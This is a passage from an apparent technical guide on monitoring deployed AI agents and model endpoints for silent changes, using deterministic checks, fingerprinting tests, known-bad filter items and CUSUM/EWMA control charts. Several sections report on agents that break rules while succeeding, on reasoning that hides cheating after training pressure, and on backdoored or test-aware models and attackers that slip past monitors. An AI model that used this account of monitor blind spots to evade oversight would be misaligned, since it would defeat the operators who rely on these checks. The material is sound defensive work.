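A deterministic check applies a fixed rule to each session and needs no baseline. Dubey wrote one that recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received, and another that confirms the agent made every required call. On sessions at the normal randomness setting, the total check caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy sessions. The statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 healthy sessions, or 17%. The two deterministic checks together caught 96% of the failures.

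Dubey had designed the rules after looking at failures in those sessions, so 120 new sessions provided a fairer test. The total check caught 54% of their failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy sessions. No false alarms in 63 sessions is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, which would mean more than 200 false alarms a day at the shop. Another check, which tested whether tool results had a valid format, had a stronger record, with no false alarms in 1,825.

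Operators should use such checks instead of charts wherever they can state exactly what must be true, for example that a refund must not exceed the price paid. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) suggests checking the fingerprint of an agent's instructions at every use and suspending the agent if the fingerprint has changed. This check is quicker and more certain than a chart of the shop's replies, however much data the chart uses.

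The rules cannot replace charts for behaviour that is acceptable in one session but suspicious across many. If the agent starts granting twice as many refunds, all within the permitted amount, a rule about amounts will pass every one. A rule also cannot detect a false but plausible value unless it can compare that value with an independent source. If a poisoned tool reports that a parcel is lost, a check that relies on the same tool will confirm the refund. The operator must also count the sessions each check examines, because a release that bypasses the check will produce no failures.

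### When outputs stay stable but the path changes

Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that charts of outputs can fail to show an important change in an agent's reasons for its decisions. They imagine an agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications but begins to approve them for different reasons. The new reasons could be easier for a fraudster to exploit, but the approval rate would stay the same until someone exploited them.

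The argument is sound, but its scope depends on which outputs one examines. An agent's reasons for approving applicants can change so that it approves different people at the same overall rate. Separate rates for new and existing customers might then reveal the change. Output statistics cannot detect it only if the old and new reasons lead to the same decision for every current applicant.

Agents often reach a correct result by improper means. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. In 254 (28%) of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, the agent broke the rules, most often by acting without permission. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successes on retail and airline tasks, and in 76 to 78% of a Mistral model's.

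*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found many violations in sessions with perfect outcome scores, but some violations are minor. The most common in Claude's sessions was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. These studies also compare runs at a single time, so they show that outcomes are weak evidence of the path an agent took, but not that the path can change while outcomes stay the same.

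In Kaplan's experiment, one version of Qwen was trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, it answered questions about seeking resources or power for itself almost the same way as a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Anyone who charted only its normal answers, with reasoning on, would have missed a large change in the model.

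As a remedy, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the agent's stated reasoning. They would embed the written reasoning from at least 500 approved sessions of a high-risk agent and average the results to get a baseline vector **g**. They would then average the latest 100 sessions to get **p** and compute

D = 1 − (**g** · **p**) / (|**g**| |**p**|).

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw groups of 500 and 100 from the approved sessions and see how large D gets by chance. The group sizes matter because the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Splitting the approved sessions into two groups of 250 instead gives only 0.008. In their simulation, the threshold from this simpler method flagged healthy high-risk agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

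With the better threshold, the method separated all seven altered agents from the ten unaltered ones. However, the simulation used random vectors in place of real reasoning, and the altered agents' vectors were made to differ by a large amount. The simulation therefore tests the arithmetic, but not whether an agent's real reasoning changes when its decisions do.

The evidence on that question is mixed. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, what an agent had written partly determined whether it would obey a planted instruction, so the text contains useful information. Strong models could extract most of it, but two weaker models missed much of it and did no better than chance when given only the first 30% of the reasoning in a banking task. Averaging embeddings is a cruder way to extract it than using either kind of model. In one run, an agent changed an account password as the attacker wanted,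 although the first half of its reasoning mentioned neither the password nor the planted instruction.

Other studies found that a model's written reasoning can omit what mattered to its decision. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame, and the paper lists this as a case where the reasoning left out the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that written reasoning can persuade readers without reflecting how the model reached its decision. In Kaplan's experiment, a classifier rated the reasoning of the three-quarters-harmful version as acceptable 94.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the version trained on correct advice. The comparison is rough because Kaplan had validated the classifier only on answers,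 but it suggests that a chart of the reasoning probably would not have caught a problem that was hidden in the answers.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone tracking only the frequency of cheating-related terms would have seen an apparent improvement.

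Narayanan and Nagaraj accept that stated reasoning is only a proxy, and that an attacker who knows the baseline could stay close to it. Some suppliers do not provide the reasoning. Where it is available, a large shift is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a shift is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Tool calls are a better record of what the agent did because it has to make them to have any effect. In Jia and colleagues' tests, strong judging models that read the agent's actual calls separated obedient runs from resistant ones almost perfectly, but by then it was too late to intervene.

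### A set of signals for the shop

The online shop could start with six charts:

| Signal | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Total blocks per day | Shows a broad failure of the filter at almost no cost |
| Blocks for refund fraud per day | Shows a narrow gap in the filter that the total would hide |
| Share of sessions that end in a refund | Reflects harmful changes to the instructions, model or memory, whatever the agent writes |
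| Share of refunds without a courier check | Shows a change of path; some refunds do not need the check, so a fixed rule would not work |
| Median tokens per session | Responds to many changes in the model, instructions and connecting code |
| Refunds that staff reverse per week | Brings in human judgement about harm that customers will not report |

Each chart adds false alarms. If each of the six charts averages one false alarm every 370 days and the charts are independent, the shop will investigate a false alarm about every two months. That is a reason to leave out embeddings and stated reasoning at first, since both shift easily and are hard to interpret. The shop can add a judging model once someone has time to label sessions regularly.

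Fixed rules should cover the rest. They would check that the filter scored every session, that each email went only to the customer's own address, that the instructions and tool descriptions match the approved versions, and that no tool contacted an unknown server. The last rule should use network records that the tools cannot edit. It is the only item in the set that would directly expose a tool that steals credentials.

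## Sending fixed test inputs on a schedule

Every one of the shop's charts can move when customers change their behaviour, even if the pipeline stays the same. An operator can remove this source of variation, usually the largest, by sending the same test inputs at regular intervals and comparing the responses with earlier ones. The shop might send its model a single letter every hour to check that the supplier has not replaced the model, or send a fraudulent refund request that the filter should block.

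Responses to the same input still vary because a model usually picks each token at random from several candidates. The candidates' probabilities also fluctuate slightly, because requests processed in the same batch affect each other's results and successive requests may run on different hardware. The operator therefore needs to collect several responses to each input and test statistically whether the old and new responses differ by more than chance would explain.

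A test input sent straight to the model tests only the model and the supplier's servers, while one sent through the shop's chat window also tests the instructions, filter, tools and connecting code. If the responses change only in the chat window, the shop should look for the cause in its own part of the pipeline. Tests in the chat window need a dummy customer account, so that a refund moves no real money.

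### Checking that the model is the same

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of text. The auditor sends the same prompts to two endpoints (each one supplier's version of a model), or to one endpoint at two different times. The test scores how closely pairs of answers match, position by position. If the model behaves the same in both cases, answers from different samples should match about as closely as answers from the same sample. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

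Checking whole answers frequently is expensive because they use many tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the test to the prompt "x" and a one-token reply. The test uses the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned) of that token and the other leading candidates. Some suppliers return these values for the top 5 to 20 candidates, and they contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

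The auditor collects several old and several new responses and averages each token's log-probability in both groups. If a token is missing from one response's list, the auditor substitutes the lowest value in that list. With *n* tokens, old averages *a*ᵢ and new averages *b*ᵢ, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

For example, if three tokens average −0.2, −2.1 and −3.0 in the old responses and −0.3, −1.8 and −3.2 in the new ones, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2.

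A permutation test shows whether an S of 0.2 is unusually large. The auditor pools the responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates S, then repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real S should be typical of the shuffled values. If only 1% of the shuffles produce an S of at least 0.2, the auditor has fairly strong evidence of a change.

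To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them, in steps from slight to severe. They applied it to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared three methods:

| Method | What it compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
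|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so cost is a stronger reason than accuracy to choose log-probability tracking over algebra questions. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting ten new responses takes nine or ten hours.

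All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that noticeably changes an agent's behaviour probably needs many more steps, but a low score on this test can't rule out a small, targeted LoRA update.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, comparing each day's responses with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about one per endpoint every fourteen months. They had no record of true changes to check against, so they set a very high threshold: S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details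 and two did not reply. One of the 37 changes was probably harmless, because only the text of the tokens had changed and the probabilities had stayed the same.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), developed a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first output tokens are almost equally likely.

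The method sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's choices, as low as possible. If a model gives two tokens the raw scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature *T* is exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*). If the scores differ by 0.01, the ratio is 1.01 at a temperature of 1 but about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.001. A tiny change in the model can therefore make one of two nearly tied tokens almost certain to be chosen. On most prompts, one token is so far ahead that a small change makes no visible difference.

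To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 102 of 131 endpoints. They collected 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, then three new answers at each check. On an extended version of TinyChange, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing achieved 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

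Raising an alarm whenever one of the two tokens goes missing would cause too many false alarms. If the tokens are equally likely, a prompt's three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so at least one of five prompts will lose a token by chance in 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the differences over the prompts and, on live endpoints, required a change to last at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. The supplier's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

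Border inputs seldom carry over from one model to another, so an operator may have to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using one general set of prompts for all models. Each check takes 800 short requests, and evidence accumulates from one check to the next, which helps detect small changes. In the paper's tests, swapping the model, its version or the server software triggered an alarm at the next check, while lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

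### When new instructions set off the alarm

Much of the research on these tests concerns relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay's customers want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for, so for them an alarm is false if the model is genuine and the relay has only added its own instructions. Model equality testing does badly by this standard. Wang and colleagues found that added instructions made it flag 67% of genuine models. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it on genuine models with various roles, temperatures and added documents, and it raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials.

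The shop, by contrast, wants to detect new instructions, because an unauthorised line in its instructions is a silent compromise. A test whose results change with the instructions is therefore useful to it. Finding the cause of a change is harder, and it helps to add a test that the instructions mostly don't affect. Wang and colleagues offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names, and record which one it picks. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 open models they tried. Added instructions caused false alarms in 7% of cases.

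Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numerical facts that the model answers consistently, even if incorrectly. Other models are less likely to make the same errors. Their test caught all 60 substitutions across six settings and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. If the wording of the shop's test answers changes but the model's tool choices and factual errors do not, the instructions or settings are the first things to check.

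Such checks are affordable even for recent commercial models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model five questions, each of which has it pick from a list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often, and 50 answers to each question were enough to get more than 99.5% of decisions right on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. One audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-off collection of 5,000 reference answers. But large changes to settings, such as a new persona, also made the test flag GPT-6 Sol every time.

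### Checking for a particular kind of harm

A supplier may update a model often, and an operator who gets an alarm each time will want to know whether the change matters. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as toxicity. A scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, and the test compares the old and new models' scores on the same prompts. An operator who rents a model should therefore save a few thousand of its answers while it is working properly.

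The test treats the evidence as winnings in a series of bets, starting with 1 unit. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the old model than to scores typical of the new one. For the next prompt, with old score *b* and new score *b*′, the test multiplies the winnings by the betting score

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses. It raises an alarm when the winnings reach 20. Suppose that ε is zero and φ gives 0.1 to the old score and −0.1 to the new one. The winnings then grow by a factor of 1.2, and 17 such results in a row would set off the alarm. If the behaviour has not changed, the bets cannot make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

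The tolerance, ε, reduces the payoff of every bet. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the measured difference between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings. Over 1,000 prompts, this divides the winnings by about 45, so a trivial difference in behaviour will not normally set off the alarm.

The method was tested with the tolerance set to zero on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had been fine-tuned to undo their safety training. Even for the least altered versions of Llama 3, the test detected the change within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs, and it needed only hundreds of samples for larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a separate translation experiment with a tolerance of 0.0072, the test nearly always detected after 100 samples that a better translator had replaced Llama 3.

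Another advantage of fixed inputs is that they can consist entirely of harmful requests like those that Kaplan's retrained models refused less often. Such requests are rare in ordinary traffic.

### Known-bad items for the filter

Testing a filter requires known-bad items, which are messages it should block. Suppose the shop sends 200 a day and the filter normally blocks 95%, missing 10. If each item independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the standard deviation of the daily misses is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. The shop could investigate whenever the filter misses 20 or more in a day, which is just over three standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce that many misses on 0.27% of days, or about once a year.

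If the catch rate falls to 90%, the expected number of misses doubles to 20. The shop then has a 53% chance of an alarm on the first day, 78% by the second and 90% by the third. The average delay is slightly under two days.

The same fault would be very hard to see in ordinary traffic. Even if every session the filter blocks is truly bad, the number of blocked sessions would fall only from 100 a day to about 95, well within its usual variation. A chart with limits three standard deviations from the mean would take about seven months, on average, to raise an alarm.

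The shop may detect a change in less than two days if it reuses the same 200 items. Many filters are classifiers that always give the same verdict on the same text. Such a filter would miss the same 10 items every day, and a single new miss would show that somebody had changed the filter or the code around it. But the result applies only to those 200 items. Fresh items test the filter on more cases but bring back the random variation, so it makes sense to keep some items and replace others.

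The mix of items determines which gaps the test can reveal. If an attacker disables the filter only for refund fraud, and 20 of the 200 items are of that kind, the misses rise from 10 to about 29. With only two such items, the misses rise to about 12, which looks like chance. The shop should therefore include enough items of each important kind and count the misses for each kind separately.

These tests would also distort the shop's other charts, since they would add 190 blocks a day to the normal 100. The shop has to subtract these blocks, using a list of test sessions that it keeps outside the pipeline. If the sessions carried a label, a compromised component could treat them differently.

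### What the tests leave unexplained or untouched

A change in responses does not reveal its cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the supplier Parasail, which explained that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. Miao and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or some other change in how the supplier runs the model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap hourly test to decide when to run a more thorough one. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends rerunning a fixed set of stress tests when the pattern of tool calls shifts.

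A passed test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test does not certify that a supplier is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples examined. A backdoored model can answer every test input as before if none contains the trigger. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find such isolated changes. A false memory entry about one customer would also not affect sessions from a dummy account.

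Faults that affect few requests can go undetected in the same way. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests, so an audit of 250 requests would have contained two misrouted ones on average. It could easily have contained none, because requests from the same conversation tended to reach the same server. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of testing detected a relay 95% of the time only if it diverted at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

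### Test inputs that somebody can recognise

A dishonest supplier that recognises a test input can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. An attacker who controls the filter can keep blocking the known-bad test items while letting other fraud through. Accidental faults don't depend on whether an input is recognised as a test, so recognition weakens the tests mainly against deliberate attacks.

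Log-probability tracking is especially easy to detect because it sends the letter "x" every hour, which few real customers do. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could recognize these requests and return consistent answers to them. They argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the supplier's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These risks may deter an established company, but they would not deter an intruder.

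The model may also recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on it. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model that an attacker has trained to behave well in tests could use the same ability to detect them.

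Operators usually rotate the inputs, keep them secret and make them resemble live traffic. Rotation limits how long a leaked or recognised input remains useful to an attacker. It also interrupts the comparison with earlier results, so the operator should run the old and new inputs side by side for a while. Fang and colleagues spent $7.07 to generate one batch of 3,696 new questions for six expensive models.

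If a supplier may be dishonest, secrecy protects test items only until their first use, because the supplier sees every prompt. The shop can still keep the list from the agent, its tools and most staff, and send the items at irregular times from accounts that look ordinary. Past sessions, with personal details removed, are the most natural source of realistic items. Fang and colleagues found that their questions still worked when rephrased as ordinary requests, but these questions offer no protection against an adversary that recognises every test.

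There is less evidence about how well these measures work for filters. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies a related defence, in which a second classifier reads the same inputs as the filter and disagreement between the two raises an alarm. When the second classifier came from the same model family, an attacker with full access to it fooled both on 11 of 20 prompts. Rotating the second classifier might limit what an attacker can learn about it, but the paper notes that this is untested.

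## Setting a baseline and computing the control chart

Whether a signal comes from ordinary traffic or from test inputs, the operator has to decide which values are normal and how far a new value can deviate before someone investigates. In the standard procedure from quality engineering, the operator collects data from a clean period, removes known causes of variation, estimates the mean and spread, chooses the smallest change worth catching, sets a threshold, and tests the chart before relying on it. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) argue in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that the early steps need much more attention, because most research concerns the chart itself.

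### Collecting and cleaning the data

The shop needs daily block counts from a period when the pipeline was working properly. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual recommendation as 25 groups of four or five measurements, so the shop should collect at least 100 days of counts.

A much shorter period makes the estimated mean unreliable. With 16 days of data, the standard error of the mean is 9.9/√16, or about 2.5 blocks. The shop could easily set its baseline at 102.5 when the true mean is 100, and healthy days would then look, on average, like a slight decline. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, shows that a typical CUSUM gives a false alarm every 465 days on average if the baseline is exactly right, but every 139 days if it is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, as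 it is here. With 100 days of data, the standard error falls to about one block.

The shop must also choose how often to count. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that combining data over longer periods removes noise but loses information. An hourly count would reveal within hours that the filter had stopped working completely. The filter normally blocks about four sessions an hour, and three straight hours without a block would occur by chance only about once in 270,000 times. The shop can also keep a daily count, which is better for detecting small changes because it smooths out the difference between day and night.

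Next, the shop removes known causes of variation by leaving out its own test items and any days with a documented one-off problem, such as an outage. It should not drop a day just because the count looks odd. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that removing valid data biases the estimates. Here, the remaining days would vary too little, which would make the limits too narrow.

Some changes in the count have known causes that recur, such as quiet Sundays or a monthly sale. The shop can predict each day's count from the weekday and the number of sessions, then chart the difference between the actual and predicted counts. Ignoring such factors makes the false alarm rate unpredictable. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports simulations in which charts designed to give a false alarm every 400 observations gave one every 267 to 443 when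 they ignored known risk factors. Charts that adjusted for these factors stayed very close to 400. The shop should fit its prediction model on one part of the clean period and set the limits on another, because a model usually fits the data used to build it better than new data.

The shop can now estimate the mean and standard deviation of its blocked-session counts. If 5,000 independent sessions each have a 2% chance of being blocked, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 9.9. The shop should compare this standard deviation with that of its real counts. If the real one is much larger, such as 15, either something besides chance is affecting the counts or the sessions are not independent, and the shop needs other methods.

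### A baseline that already contains the fault

A chart can only detect departures from its baseline. If the filter was already failing for a tenth of traffic throughout the clean period, the shop will record a mean of 90 and treat it as normal. The chart won't signal this failure until somebody repairs the filter, when the count will rise to 100 and probably set off an alarm. An unexplained improvement is therefore worth investigating too.

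If the fault instead began halfway through the baseline period, the baseline mixes days averaging 100 with days averaging 90, so its mean is 95 and its standard deviation is about 10.9. Days with the fault then average less than half a standard deviation below the baseline mean, and a CUSUM that would have caught the fault in about 10 days with a clean baseline takes roughly two months. The shop can often spot such a drop by plotting the baseline data before using them, or by comparing the first and last months.

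Counts alone cannot reveal a fault that was present from the first day, so the shop needs evidence that does not depend on its own history. It can check that the instructions, tools and settings match the approved versions, have staff read a random sample of sessions, and send known-bad items to see whether the filter catches the share its maker specified. It could also build a second copy of the pipeline from trusted parts and run old requests through both. These checks matter most for newly installed components, which, like postmark-mcp, may have little or no clean history.

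### Shewhart, moving-average and CUSUM charts

A Shewhart chart judges each value by itself. With a baseline mean μ and standard deviation σ, it raises an alarm when a new value x is

above μ + 3σ or below μ − 3σ.

The shop's limits are 70.3 and 129.7. If the count is normally distributed, a healthy day has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside them, so false alarms occur about 370 days apart on average (1/0.0027).

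Suppose the filter stops working for a tenth of traffic. The mean falls to 90, a drop of about one standard deviation, which leaves the lower limit only two standard deviations below the new mean. The chance of crossing it on any day is about 0.0228, so the average delay before detection is 1/0.0228, or about 44 days. This assumes that the standard deviation stays the same. It actually shrinks a little as the count falls, and an exact calculation gives about 60 days.

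The chart is slow because it discards information. Ten days in a row at around 90 would be very unusual for a healthy filter, but no single one of them is. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart keeps some memory of earlier days by computing

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,

where z₀ is the baseline mean and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the previous day's 12.8%. The chart raises an alarm when zᵢ leaves the limits

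μ ± Lσ √( (λ/(2 − λ)) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ) ),

where L sets the width. The last factor matters only in the first couple of weeks. With L = 2.938, the shop's limits then settle at about 90.3 and 109.7. They are much narrower than the Shewhart limits because an average varies less than a single day's count.

A CUSUM adds up deviations instead of averaging them. It first converts each value to standard deviations from the mean, yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, then keeps one sum for increases and another for decreases:

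C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance, k, is the largest daily deviation that does not increase either sum. It brings both sums back towards zero while the process is healthy.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for all three charts. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the EWMA uses the settings above. The figures for blocks per day are rounded.

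| Fall in the mean | Blocks per day | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 95 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 90 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 80 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a fall of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. According to JMP, the Shewhart chart is faster for shifts larger than about 2.5 standard deviations, or 25 blocks a day. The Shewhart chart also suits faults that last only a day, because a CUSUM may not have time to build up. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support running a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or EWMA. If the shop does so, it should expect a false alarm as often as every 206 days, because the two charts' false alarm rates nearly add up.

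The EWMA with λ = 0.2 performs almost exactly like the CUSUM. Raising λ to 0.4 puts more weight on recent days, so the chart detects large changes faster but small ones slightly more slowly. Zwetsloot and colleagues consider the EWMA easier to understand, while the CUSUM has a stronger theoretical justification.

Some faults change the spread but not the mean. For example, a logging bug might count some of one day's blocks on the next day, so the daily counts vary more but the total stays the same. The textbook chapter describes a CUSUM of v = (√|y| − 0.822)/0.349, which rises when values are unusually far from the mean in either direction. It detects a 50% increase in the standard deviation after about 19 observations, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart of v with the same false alarm rate.

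### The running sum day by day

The shop can do the CUSUM arithmetic directly in blocks. The allowance of 0.5 standard deviations is about 5 blocks, and the threshold of 5 standard deviations is about 50. Each day, the shop subtracts the count from 100, subtracts another 5, and adds the result to the running sum for decreases. If the sum falls below zero, the shop resets it to zero.

In this invented example, the filter stops working for a tenth of traffic at the start of day 4:

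| Day | Blocks | Daily contribution | Running sum | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −9 | 0 | 100.8 |
| 2 | 93 | +2 | 2 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 101 | −6 | 0 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 88 | +7 | 7 | 97.3 |
| 5 | 97 | −2 | 5 | 97.2 |
| 6 | 84 | +11 | 16 | 94.6 |
| 7 | 91 | +4 | 20 | 93.9 |
| 8 | 79 | +16 | 36 | 90.9 |
| 9 | 96 | −1 | 35 | 91.9 |
| 10 | 86 | +9 | 44 | 90.7 |
| 11 | 92 | +3 | 47 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 83 | +12 | 59 | 89.4 |

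The sum passes 50 on day 12, the ninth day of the fault. The EWMA falls below its lower limit of about 90.3 on the same day. The Shewhart chart has given no alarm by then, because the lowest count, 79, is still above its limit of 70.3.

The sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the fault began around day 4, and the shop can compare that date with its release log. The shop can also estimate the new mean by dividing the sum by the nine days since day 3, then subtracting the result and the allowance from the baseline. This gives 100 − 5 − 59/9, or about 88, compared with a true mean of 90.

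### Choosing the smallest change and the threshold

The shop uses an allowance of half a standard deviation because it wants to detect a fall of one standard deviation. A count of 95 is about equally likely whether the mean is 100 or 90, so a lower count is evidence of the fault and a higher count is evidence against it. With an allowance of 5, the sum rises on days below 95 and falls on days above it.

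Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that an allowance of δ/2 gives the shortest average delay in detecting a change of size δ, among all charts with the same false alarm interval. The guarantee applies only to changes of that size. A chart with a smaller allowance detects smaller changes sooner and larger ones later.

The shop should choose δ according to the size of change that would do harm, since a long enough series can reveal changes too small to need action. A fault that lets through ten extra bad sessions a day will let through about 100 before the alarm. If the shop can tolerate that, one standard deviation is a reasonable target. Otherwise, it needs a less noisy signal, such as the daily known-bad items for the filter, because changing the CUSUM settings alone will not help much.

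The threshold depends on how many false alarms the team has time to investigate. Lowering it from 5 to 4 reduces the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 to 8.4 days, but false alarms come every 168 days instead of every 465. *AIM-CU*, a free tool by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), suggests CUSUM settings for an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates the delay. According to its disclaimer, using the code does not imply FDA endorsement.

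The time between false alarms varies widely around its average. For a Shewhart chart that averages 370 days between false alarms, half of the intervals are shorter than about 256 days, and about one in thirteen is shorter than 30 days. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is wrong.

Errors in the estimated standard deviation also affect the threshold. In the textbook chapter's simulations, a common estimator fell below the true value half of the time and below 90% of it one time in ten. An underestimate makes the limits too narrow, and the operator can guard against this by widening them. In the chapter's example with 100 baseline measurements, raising L for the EWMA chart from 2.938 to 3.384 gives 90% confidence that false alarms will average at least 465 observations apart.

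### One chart for everyone or one for each group

Now suppose the tenth of traffic that bypasses the filter comes entirely from the shop's business customers. They account for 500 sessions a day, which normally produce 10 blocks, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The fault reduces their blocks to zero. This drop is one standard deviation on the chart of all customers, but 3.2 standard deviations on a chart of business customers.

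The difference arises because the separate chart leaves out the noise from the other 4,500 sessions. If a group makes up a share *g* of traffic and contains the whole fault, its chart shows the change 1/√*g* times as clearly as the total does. For a tenth of traffic, that is √10, or about 3.2. The group's lower Shewhart limit is 0.6, so a count of zero sets off an alarm on the first day. A healthy filter would produce a zero count about once in 24,000 days.

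A Shewhart chart can be slow to detect a partial failure when counts are small. If the filter fails for only half of the business customers, their count falls from 10 to 5, but the chart gives an alarm only at zero, so it would usually miss the fault for months. A CUSUM would detect it in about six days. The normal distribution is only a rough approximation for such small counts, but the international standard outlined in iTeh's *Control charts* includes CUSUM schemes designed for counts.

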